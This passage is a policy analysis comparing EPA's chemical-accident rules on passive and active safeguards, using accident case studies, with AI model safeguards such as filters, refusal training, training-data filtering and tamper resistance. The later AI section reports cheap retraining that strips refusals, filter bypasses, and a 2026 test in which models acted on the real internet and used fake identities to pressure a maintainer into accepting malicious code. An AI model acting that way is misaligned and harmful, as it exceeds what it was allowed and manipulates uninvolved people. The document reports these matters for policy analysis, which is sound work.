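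EPA responded by letting operators count active systems in the alternative scenario. It also said they could voluntarily show the public how much such a system would reduce a release like the worst case. These options give an operator some credit with its neighbours and the fire service, but they don't change its Program level and so don't reduce its duties. The objection is correct on this point, because EPA did give up an incentive.

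The loss matters more because EPA was reluctant to order anyone to install equipment. In its 1993 proposal, as quoted by the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, EPA wanted operators to document either a plan to install systems that detect, contain or mitigate releases, or their reasons for not installing them. The site's management would make the initial decision. When a regulator leaves the choice to the operator, lighter duties are one of the few rewards it can offer.

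But the incentive would affect only some sites. The credit would change nothing where the nearest house is so close that it would be within the distance even with a scrubber, as at many waterworks. Elsewhere, the credit might discourage better safeguards, because a company that could qualify by installing a scrubber would have less reason to hold a smaller stock or build a dike, which would both keep working through a power cut. By counting passive systems and smaller quantities but not active systems, EPA steers operators towards safeguards that need less attention.

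### Why EPA rejected a risk score

With a risk score, EPA could have given a scrubber partial credit instead of counting it fully or ignoring it. The score would have added a few points for the scrubber to points for the quantity of chemical, its toxicity and the number of people nearby. EPA agreed that the Programs should reflect risk as far as possible, but it knew of no accepted way to combine the factors that commenters suggested.

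EPA also objected to particular factors. It argued that weather varies too much to set a level of risk, and that quantity alone is a poor guide because a chemical's location and handling can completely change how many people it could reach. In 1995 EPA had itself proposed using the number of employees, with the heaviest duties starting at 100 full-time staff in certain industries. It dropped the idea after commenters replied that this could encourage companies to cut jobs, and that a small site might be more dangerous because it had less money for safety.

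Delaware had already tried a simple risk-based system. According to EPA, smaller companies and those without technical staff had great difficulty using it and relied on state officials to work out whether the rules applied to them. Delaware advised EPA not to try a similar system nationwide.

Delaware had fewer than 100 covered sites, while EPA expected 66,000 nationally. About 62,000 of those were outside the chemical and refining industries, where companies were less likely to employ anyone who could do the scoring. If each site had needed one day of an official's time, the work would have taken about 300 people a full year. EPA feared that this burden would delay the rules and discourage states from taking on the program. It also rejected a looser version, in which it would list the risk factors and leave the judgement to sites or local agencies, because that would make each decision even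 more complicated.

Delaware's difficulties are useful evidence against risk scoring, though they don't prove that every score would fail. The state had a simple formula and few sites, and officials still ended up doing much of the work. A score that included the reliability of active equipment would have been harder to use, because somebody would first have had to produce the missing failure data. Even so, EPA could have made scoring optional, so that a large chemical company could use it and a farm supplier with no engineer could ignore it.

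EPA argued that its Programs already accounted for risk in a cruder way, through the distance test and the accident records of whole industries. The Programs do not account for how likely a particular site is to have an accident. Active equipment and good management would mainly reduce that likelihood, so operators who invest in them get no credit in their Program level.

The argument about workload depends on the number of sites, which is far lower than first estimated. The 1993 draft was expected to affect 140,000 facilities (*EPA's proposed risk management rule would affect 140,000 facilities*, in the trade magazine *Hazmat World*), but by 2023 the rule covered about 11,500. An explosion can break a water main as easily now as in 1996, but EPA would have far fewer scrubbers to review, particularly if it looked only at those that could move a process into Program 1. It would still need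 more inspectors, because the 2010 target of 5% of facilities a year would mean about 575 visits, few of which would allow time to check whether a scrubber will start when the power fails.

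## What accidents and failure rates show about both kinds of safeguard

When EPA decided in 1996 to credit passive safeguards but not active ones, it gave no failure rates for either. Accident investigations and engineers' failure tables supply some of the missing evidence. They show that fires and floods can disable active equipment just when a site needs it. They also show that walls leak and collapse, and that a building can make a leak deadlier for the people inside.

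The table classifies the main safeguards in six accidents under EPA's definitions. "Prevention" marks safeguards that work before the chemical escapes.

| Accident | Safeguard | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Refrigeration | Prevention, needs power | The company had shut it down months earlier |
| | Flare | Active | Out of service for maintenance |
| | Scrubber | Active | On standby, and too small |
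| Crosby, Texas, 2017 | Refrigeration and its backups | Prevention, mostly needs power | One flood disabled nearly all of it |
| Philadelphia, 2019 | Acid dump system | Active | Worked |
| | Water cannons | Active | Fire cut the remote control; started by hand about 40 minutes into the release |
| Buncefield, England, 2005 | Containment walls | Passive | Leaked |
| Deer Park, Texas, 2019 | Containment wall | Passive | Gave way five days after the fire started |
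| La Porte, Texas, 2014 | Building | Passive | Trapped gas around the workers |
| | Ventilation fans | Active | Already out of order |

### Equipment that was already out of use

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at the Bhopal pesticide plant. The reaction heated the tank until its relief valve opened, and gas poured from a vent pipe over the surrounding neighbourhoods.

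The plant had a refrigeration unit that would have slowed the reaction by keeping the chemical cold, but the company had shut it down about six months earlier. The flare should have burned off escaping gas, but workers had disconnected it to repair its pipe. The scrubber was on standby, and it is unclear whether it helped once the release began. Even in full working order, the scrubber and flare would have been too small for the amount of gas that escaped.

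EPA's worst-case calculation would have excluded all of this equipment, so shutting it down would not have made the result wrong. A rule that credited the scrubber and flare would have counted protection that the plant didn't have. Of these accidents, Bhopal gives the strongest reason to ask whether an owner can switch a safeguard off.

The accident is a weaker argument for relying on passive barriers. The tank was partly buried, and it didn't burst. The gas escaped through the pipework high above the ground, where a dike could not have held it.

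### When the accident disables the equipment

At Crosby, the chemical company Arkema made organic peroxides, some of which decompose and catch fire unless they are kept cold. The plant stored these in refrigerated warehouses. If the power failed, it could use emergency generators, liquid nitrogen or refrigerated trailers. According to CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), flooding from Hurricane Harvey defeated all of these layers of protection. (CSB is the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate companies.)

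As the flood rose, workers cut power to most of the warehouses before the water reached the electrical equipment. At about 2 a.m. on 28 August 2017, the water reached the main transformers and the whole site lost power. The generators started automatically, but the rising water forced the crew to turn them off. The liquid nitrogen piping was also under water.

The crew had to move more than 350,000 pounds of peroxides into nine trailers, and loaded about 2,160 of the containers by hand because the forklifts were failing. Three of the trailers couldn't reach high ground, and they lost cooling after water got into their fuel tanks. They burned on 31 August and 1 September. Emergency responders burned the other six on 3 September so residents could go home. Twenty-one people had sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes, and more than 200 residents had been out of their homes for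 a week.

The crew at Crosby had to turn off its generators by hand because of the flood. At Bhopal, the company had shut down the refrigeration long before the accident. A rule based only on whether somebody can switch a safeguard off would treat the two cases alike, even though the generators needed a better location and Bhopal's refrigeration needed an owner that kept it running.

The trailers show how much location mattered. CSB thought the six on high ground were probably still cooling their contents after the other three had burned. All nine depended on powered refrigeration, but they differed in whether the water could reach them.

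Arkema had also misjudged the flood. Its insurer had warned of the risk in 2016, but apart from a former manager, the plant's employees seemed unaware of the warning. Long-serving staff could not remember more than two feet of water on the site, and Harvey brought more than five feet to some areas. An operator judging whether its dike would survive could make the same mistake. (Arkema did not consider the warehouses covered by EPA's rules, so nobody had to make that judgement for them.)

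#### One acid safeguard worked and another did not

A corroded pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery on 21 June 2019, releasing a cloud of about 95% propane and 2.5% hydrogen fluoride. The cloud ignited two minutes later. CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) describes what happened to the two systems meant to limit an acid release.

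The first was a dump system, which drains acid from the damaged unit into a separate drum. An operator in the control room activated it after the cloud ignited. It removed about 339,000 pounds of acid, roughly 65 times the 5,239 pounds the refinery estimated had escaped.

The second was a set of water cannons that absorb acid vapour. Their control link failed at ignition, and a backup power system failed nine seconds later. The operator tried to start the pumps ten minutes into the fire, but nothing happened. A colleague tried to reach them on foot, but the heat was too great. A shift supervisor in firefighting gear finally started the pump by hand, about 40 minutes into the release. The refinery estimated that the water captured 1,968 pounds of acid, about 38% of what escaped. CSB knew of no harm from the acid outside the refinery, though about 117,000 people lived within a mile.

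The water cannons illustrate EPA's argument that an accident can destroy the equipment meant to control it. CSB adds that water sprays were also damaged or had problems in hydrogen fluoride accidents in 1987 and 2009. But the dump system was active too, and it probably did more than anything else to prevent a catastrophe. A rule that ignores active systems would give the refinery no credit for it.

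EPA could reply that the refinery was lucky. CSB warns that a fire could disable a dump system in the same way as the water cannons. The drum that received the acid was only about 200 feet from a vessel that exploded 20 minutes after the fire began, and fragments flew as far as 2,100 feet. CSB recommended protecting the cables, controls and power supplies from fire and explosions, which would make the active systems more likely to survive.

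Another refinery safeguard that needs no power is an additive that reduces how much of the acid turns into vapour. In documents for its refinery in Torrance, California, ExxonMobil expected a 50% reduction in airborne acid from an open release, such as a burst pipe, and an 89% reduction with physical barriers around likely leak points. Even a safeguard that works without power can be very hard for an outsider to check. CSB obtained these documents only after a federal appeals court ordered the company to produce them, and the Philadelphia refinery said it had no information on how well its own additive worked.

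### Walls that leaked or collapsed

In December 2005, a gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. A separate switch should have stopped the flow but didn't, and petrol spilled over the top. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that spread to more than 20 tanks.

Concrete walls around the tanks were supposed to contain any spill. They leaked at their joints and at holes left from construction, so fuel and contaminated firefighting water escaped and polluted the groundwater. To find these faults, an inspector would have had to examine the seals and ask whether they could withstand a fire, not just measure the height and length of the walls.

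The walls also did not contain the vapour that exploded. CSB's *Storage Tank Fire at Intercontinental Terminals Company, LLC (ITC) Terminal* (2023) summarises a similar accident in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, in 2009. Gasoline overflowed from a tank into a dike, turning to a fine spray as it fell and forming a large vapour cloud. The explosions and fire damaged 17 of the site's 48 petroleum tanks and reached homes and businesses outside it.

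These accidents show a weakness in how EPA credits dikes around flammable liquids. The calculation assumes that all the vapour comes from a pool on the ground. If the liquid breaks into spray as it falls from an overflowing tank, much more vapour can form than the calculation predicts. EPA's rules don't generally cover gasoline tanks, but a listed flammable liquid could overflow in the same way.

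#### A wall that held for five days

At Deer Park on 17 March 2019, a pump seal failed beside a tank of naphtha and butane. The area had no gas detectors, so the leak went unnoticed for about 30 minutes before it caught fire. The tank also had no valve that workers could close remotely. The main report on the fire concerns a wall that failed much later in the accident.

The tank was one of 15 inside a single concrete wall about four feet high. CSB found that this shared area helped the fire spread, because burning fuel floated on the firefighting water and flowed past other tanks. The fire safety code required drainage channels or low walls between the tanks, but the site did not have enough of them. A passive barrier can therefore keep a spill away from the neighbours while helping a fire reach more of the tanks inside.

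The wall was high enough to meet the code and could hold the contents of the largest tank. But several tanks released their contents, and firefighters added water and foam for days. The water probably soaked the soil, making it press harder on the wall. On 22 March, two days after firefighters put out the main fire, part of the wall moved sideways, opening a gap about ten feet wide. Between 470,000 and 523,000 barrels of fuel, chemicals, foam and contaminated water escaped into nearby waterways, and the Coast Guard closed seven miles of the Houston Ship Channel.

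This is strong evidence against treating a wall as permanent protection, but weaker evidence against the credit EPA gives walls in its worst-case calculation. That calculation estimates how far vapour, blast or heat would travel, mostly from the early part of a release, and the wall held throughout that period. The wall's later collapse caused water pollution, which the calculation doesn't measure. EPA's rules also did not cover the tank, because of an exemption for this flammable mixture.

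Even so, Deer Park shows a gap in EPA's condition that a barrier must survive the event that triggers the release. The wall easily survived the failure of a pump seal but not the days of firefighting that followed, and the condition doesn't clearly require the operator to consider the effects of firefighting.

Active equipment performed poorly too. Fire trucks had to supply the tank's fixed foam system, but flames surrounded the hose connection. Crews also feared that adding foam would make the tank overflow, because its level gauge wasn't working. A fixed water nozzle designed to reach the tank's pipework was already in flames. The CSB concluded that other active equipment, such as gas detectors and remote shut-off valves, could have slowed or prevented the spread of the fire.

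### A building can protect neighbours and endanger workers

On 15 November 2014, methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped inside a building at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The release, which CSB (2019) put at nearly 24,000 pounds, killed four workers.

If this building had met EPA's conditions, it would have qualified for the usual 45% reduction in the worst-case release rate. But gas that stays indoors is more concentrated for anyone inside. CSB (2015) found that the release inside an enclosed, unventilated building contributed to the deaths. The trade publication CHEManager (2015) reported that investigators thought the enclosure served no essential manufacturing purpose.

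The ventilation fans on the third floor, where the leak occurred, were not working. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that the plant had put in an "urgent" work order for one of them less than a month before, so the fans, like Bhopal's flare, were already out of use before the release. The investigators said the air would have been lethal even with the fans running, because the whole ventilation system had so many problems. The floor also had no detector for the gas.

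Working fans would have discharged the toxic gas outdoors, so a stronger system might have saved the workers by sending more of it towards the neighbours. EPA's distance calculation covers only the danger to neighbours, so it can give credit for an enclosure without counting the extra danger inside.

After Bhopal, DuPont moved the same plant's methyl isocyanate process into an open structure, with equipment to send leaks to an incinerator. CSB described this as inherently safer design and criticised the company for not doing something similar for methyl mercaptan. Under EPA's definitions, though, DuPont gave up a passive barrier, the walls, and relied partly on active equipment, so an operator seeking the most credit in EPA's calculation would have had a reason to keep the walls.

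### How engineers estimate failure rates

Accident reports can show in detail how a safeguard failed, but they are a poor guide to how often safeguards fail, because investigators seldom write long reports about a dike that held a spill or a scrubber that absorbed a leak. The six accidents here are also a selection, so counting the failures of passive and active safeguards among them would prove little.

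Engineers use a method called layers of protection analysis to estimate how often a fault, such as a sticking gauge, will get past every safeguard and cause an accident. They start with how often the fault occurs and multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry organisation, published typical probabilities in its handbook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001):

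| Safeguard | Type | Published range for failure when needed | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dike | Passive | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Relief valve | Active | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Automatic shutdown, basic grade | Active | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Depends on design |
| Automatic shutdown, next grade up | Active | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Depends on design |
| Trained operator with 10 minutes to respond | Human action | Certain failure to 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

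These figures don't show that passive safeguards are always more reliable than active ones. A relief valve has the same typical failure rate as a dike, and a well-designed automatic shutdown can fail less than 1 time in 100. Operators fail most often, so EPA's credit for written filling limits looks generous. The comparison isn't exact, because following a routine limit is easier than responding to an emergency.

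The values are rounded and apply only if the company designs, tests and maintains the safeguard properly. They are useful for deciding whether a plant needs another layer, but they can't show whether a particular scrubber will work after two years without maintenance, which was one of EPA's concerns.

#### A short example

Suppose a tank's gauge sticks once every ten years during filling. A separate sensor sounds an alarm, and the operator fails to respond one time in ten. An automatic shut-off also fails one time in ten. If the tank overflows, the dike fails one time in 100. The frequency of a spill beyond the dike is:

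0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

That is once in 100,000 years. Without the dike, the same spill would happen once in 1,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if each safeguard qualifies for credit. According to CSB, the handbook requires a safeguard to be effective against the consequence in question, independent of the initial failure and the other credited safeguards, and possible to check. The high-level alarms at the Buncefield depot weren't independent of the initial failure. They relied on the same gauge that had stuck, so they never sounded. If the example used that arrangement, the operator's response would get no credit, and the tank would overflow once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000.

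The shut-off switch at Buncefield also did not work, because nobody had secured its test lever in the working position. Without credit for its switch, the tank in the example would overflow every time the gauge stuck, or once in ten years. The dike would still reduce the spread of liquid, but it would get no credit against an explosion of vapour that formed before the liquid reached the ground.

#### Four credits that one flood cancelled

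Arkema had used the same method at Crosby. In 2013, its review team considered what would happen if a refrigerated warehouse lost power. The team rated the risk as intolerable without safeguards, then gave two credits for the emergency generators, one for the liquid nitrogen and one for moving the peroxides elsewhere. With these four credits, the team rated the risk as tolerable and recommended nothing more.

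In the usual version of the method, each credit represents a tenfold reduction in frequency. If the power failed once every two years, four credits would reduce a loss of all cooling to once in 20,000 years. But if a flood that disables every backup comes once in 1,000 years, the flood alone would cause a loss of cooling 20 times as often as the analysis predicted. Another generator at the same height would make almost no difference, because the flood would disable it too.

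Under Arkema's own guidance, a safeguard earned no credit if the initial event could disable it. The review team could have applied that rule to flooding, but its review doesn't mention floods. CSB concluded that none of the safeguards qualified in a flood as severe as Harvey, although they would probably have been adequate in a flood expected once in 100 years.

The Crosby accident shows both the value and the limits of using this method instead of EPA's line. Under this method, independent active equipment gets credit, and a wall would get none if the event that causes the accident would also destroy it. But someone has to think of that event first. EPA's worst case has no stated cause, which avoids only part of this problem.

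### What the accident counts can show

EPA treats the fall in reported accidents between 2014 and 2023 as a sign that existing prevention programs work. It argues that program-wide accident data are a better basis for costly new requirements than information about individual incidents.

The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, disputes this. In *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), it points out that the figures predate the core provisions of the 2024 amendments. The group also cites about $540 million in damage a year and repeated accidents at several facilities.

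A 45% fall is too large to dismiss as ordinary year-to-year variation, so the improvement is probably real. But the totals can't separate the effect of EPA's rules from other possible causes, such as newer equipment or changes in which plants are operating. The group's damage figure shows that there is still a lot of harm to prevent, but not how much of it the 2024 amendments would prevent. The repeated accidents are more useful evidence, because they suggest that some sites do not fix their problems even after a release.

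The counts also give every accident equal weight, so the Philadelphia fire counts the same as a leak that injures one worker. An industry estimate put the fire's property damage at $750 million. If EPA's records contain a similar figure, the fire accounts for about 14% of the decade's damage. The number of accidents could therefore fall while the total damage rose.

EPA's accident totals leave out some serious accidents. Its rules did not cover the peroxides at Crosby or the fuel mixture at Deer Park, so those fires would not normally appear in the totals, even though people were evacuated or ordered to stay indoors.

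The totals don't divide accidents by Program level, and a breakdown would be hard to interpret. The conditions for Program 1 already select processes with few offsite accidents, so a low accident count in that program could reflect empty surroundings, good dikes or both.

EPA also can't use the totals to compare dikes with scrubbers, because it would need to know how often each kind of safeguard had to work as well as how often it failed. The database leaves out leaks that a dike or scrubber contained well enough to prevent reportable harm.

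## Which AI safeguards a developer can switch off

An AI developer can switch off most of its safeguards, much as the owner of the Bhopal plant shut down the plant's refrigeration. The developer can often do this within minutes, and people outside the company may see no sign of the change. A few safeguards are harder to undo because the developer builds them into the model during training.

A large language model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. Developers of closed models keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone can download, run and retrain a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also run and retrain the model.

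### How the main safeguards work

Filters, also called classifiers, are separate AI systems that read what users send and what the model writes, and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, put filters on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. If the filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also offers the same underlying model, with some of the filters lifted, to approved organisations under the name Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it still used this arrangement in November.

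Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The result is part of the weights, so no other software has to run.

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer's software adds before each conversation. In its safety documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. The company largely addressed this by changing the system prompt on its claude.ai website. This safeguard resembles the written filling limit on a chemical tank, because the developer can rewrite the instructions at any time. It also protects only people who use the model through that website.

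Developers can also check who their customers are and monitor how they use the models. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Identity checks have limits, though. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

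Restricted access means offering a model only to selected users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. Weight security protects a closed model from theft through measures such as encryption and limits on which staff can copy the weights. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

The table compares these safeguards. The entries on speed and visibility are judgements based on how each one works.

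| Safeguard | Does it need continuing operation? | Can the developer turn it off, and how quickly? | Does it survive release or theft of the weights? | Can an outsider tell whether it is on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Yes | Yes, in minutes | No | Partly, by testing the public service |
| Refusal training | No | Yes, by retraining or by using an earlier version | Yes, but others can remove it cheaply | Mostly, by testing the model |
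| System prompt | Yes | Yes, in minutes | No | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Account checks and monitoring | Yes | Yes, in minutes | No | Account checks yes, monitoring hardly |
| Restricted access | Yes | Yes, in minutes | No | Partly, but not who has private access |
| Weight security | Yes | Yes, though some parts take longer | No | Not without an audit |
| Filtered training data | No | Only by more training, or by training another model | Yes, but retraining can restore the knowledge | Partly, by testing what the model knows |

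Refusal training would be passive under EPA's definition, but it is easy to remove. Filters are active because somebody has to run and update them.

The last column applies mainly to models that the public can use. A company can filter its public product while its own staff use the same weights without filters. An outsider who tests the public product learns nothing about that internal use.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

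The best-known evidence that a safeguard can last comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

To find that material, the researchers made a list of key terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

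The researchers then tested the models on a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the version of the test with answers that are harder to guess, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on the subject. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 305 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models also did not regain the knowledge when retrained on harmless encyclopedia text, but a method that scrambles a finished model's handling of dangerous topics quickly stopped working. Many customers retrain models for ordinary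 reasons and could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

But 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the models' original training text. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do a little retraining could afford to do more. They think finding good text to retrain on would be harder, since the set of questions and documents they used had cost its creators more than $200,000.

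That obstacle would slow an outsider far more than the developer. A developer has to find dangerous documents before it can remove them, so it may well have a collection of the text that would undo the safeguard.

#### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific summary containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered them well. The scrambling method helped against this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination the researchers tried withstood retraining and supplied information together.

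This is a serious gap for models that can search the web. The researchers point out that a person could search for the same information without the model, which limits the extra danger. That argument is weaker if the model can explain or combine what it finds better than the person could.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and open the database only to trusted users. This would let legitimate research continue, but the limit on access would be a safeguard that the developer could switch off.

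Filtering also seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for shaping its behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from text almost anywhere in the data.

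#### Later results point both ways

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering worked better as the models grew. For the largest, it slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing. This is encouraging because the models regulators worry about are far larger than those in the experiments. However, the figure describes how far behind a filtered model starts, and retraining could still close the gap with little computing.

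*DETER* (2026) gives a reason to worry about that. It also used medical knowledge, in models of up to about a billion weights. When the researchers used filtering alone, retraining on only 0.10 million tokens undid it. When they also trained the model to suppress the subject, it took 2.09 million tokens, about 21 times as many. They call both amounts small.

The lower figure is about one three-thousandth of what O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. The experiments differ in subject, model size and how they measured recovery, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the gap is so large that a regulator could not treat "we filtered the training data" as a standard level of protection, as an engineer can with a dike of known area and height.

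Some developers already rely on leaving viral data out of training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the training data for Evo 2, an open model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a model of proteins, also relies on leaving out viral data, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

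### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make refusals hard to remove, for example by training the model to withstand simulated attacks. If this worked, it would protect against a wider range of requests than filtering out a single subject.

The evidence so far is poor. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models had built-in defences against tampering. The researchers scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

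For every model, including the five with defences, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. This shows that a developer can't release a model's weights and count on the model to keep refusing. The experiment tested refusals, so it doesn't show that filtered training data would fail as easily.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared inventors' results with those of outside testers. Inventors often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but outside testers found that the best lasted only several hundred. The results from O'Brien and colleagues call for similar caution because they tested their own models, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks probably exist.

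Counting steps can also make a defence sound stronger than it is. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that the model's safeguards would fail and asked how much harm the model could then do. EPA's worst-case scenario similarly assumes that the chemical tank fails.

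In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They retrained an open-weight model to comply with dangerous requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

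The resulting versions generally scored below o3, a model OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger level. For biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach that level.

OpenAI could therefore defend the release without claiming that the safeguards would last. This defense depends on the model being too weak to cause severe harm, so it doesn't apply to stronger models. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos-class models could give malicious users substantial help in hacking and biology. The same test might well have ruled out publishing the weights of such a model.

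OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from existing open models. On most biology tests, another open model scored about as well. EPA's calculation doesn't let an operator discount its chlorine tank just because a neighbour's tank would reach the same houses. Comparing a new model with existing ones makes more sense for AI, where an attacker can choose among models, but it could let developers justify a series of releases that each add a little danger.

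The test also produced some evidence on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology sources, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. This doesn't conflict with the results from removing nearly all the text on a subject, because halving it leaves plenty to learn from. But a developer could truthfully say it had reduced dangerous data even if the reduction made no clear difference.

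According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against hostile retraining before release.

### Tests that ran with the filters off

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge against a simulated network 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that models took on the real internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

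In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer who maintained the project, but a human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

AISI chose to turn off the developers' hacking filters, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. It also allowed internet access because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was intentionally running without those safeguards. The people the model targeted had no part in the decision. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing its account on 4 August.

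AISI didn't notice what the models were doing at first either. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reassessed it quickly enough.

The filters would probably have interrupted the attack, since Anthropic had found that they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its hacking tests. But they would also have interrupted AISI's test. A tester who wants to know the worst a model can do has to turn the filters off and use other protection, such as tight limits on internet access.

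The models still had whatever good behaviour their developers had trained into them, but it didn't prevent the attack. AISI had not told the models to avoid real people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. AISI also said that faulty instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs, which may have pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and it later counted a fourth. Anthropic said it had run the models without hacking filters, "as is standard" for such tests. It had chosen to remove that safeguard, but did not know that a second one was missing because a configuration error had given the test environment internet access. An outside partner had built the environment.

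Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring.

### Safeguards that changed after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard for requests about building advanced AI systems. If the model detected such a request, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had made that choice itself and disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

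AI researchers found the paragraph within hours and objected strongly. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Some critics wanted more, including Willison (2026), who welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but wanted the company to drop the restriction.

Outsiders knew about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had written it down. A user who got a poor answer could not have told whether the safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused it. It would be just as hard to notice that a company had quietly removed a safeguard that affected three requests in 10,000.

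Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters again later that month. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed them and got the model to identify software weaknesses, so the US government restricted access on 12 June. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same weaknesses, but it trained a new filter in close cooperation with the government, which lifted its restrictions on 30 June. According to Anthropic, the new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. US government researchers tested both the old and new filters, and Anthropic announced the change publicly.

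Filters have the advantage that a developer can strengthen them in weeks if somebody finds a weakness, whereas it can do nothing about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The public could also see some effects of these filters. When Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less capable. The software blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside testing company took a day to show that the weights were the same and that a filter was sending hard tasks to a weaker model. In September, Anthropic's results showed Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a programming test because of the filters. Outsiders can look for such a gap if they have an unfiltered version to compare, but they learn only about the version they test.

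### How far the comparison with a dike goes

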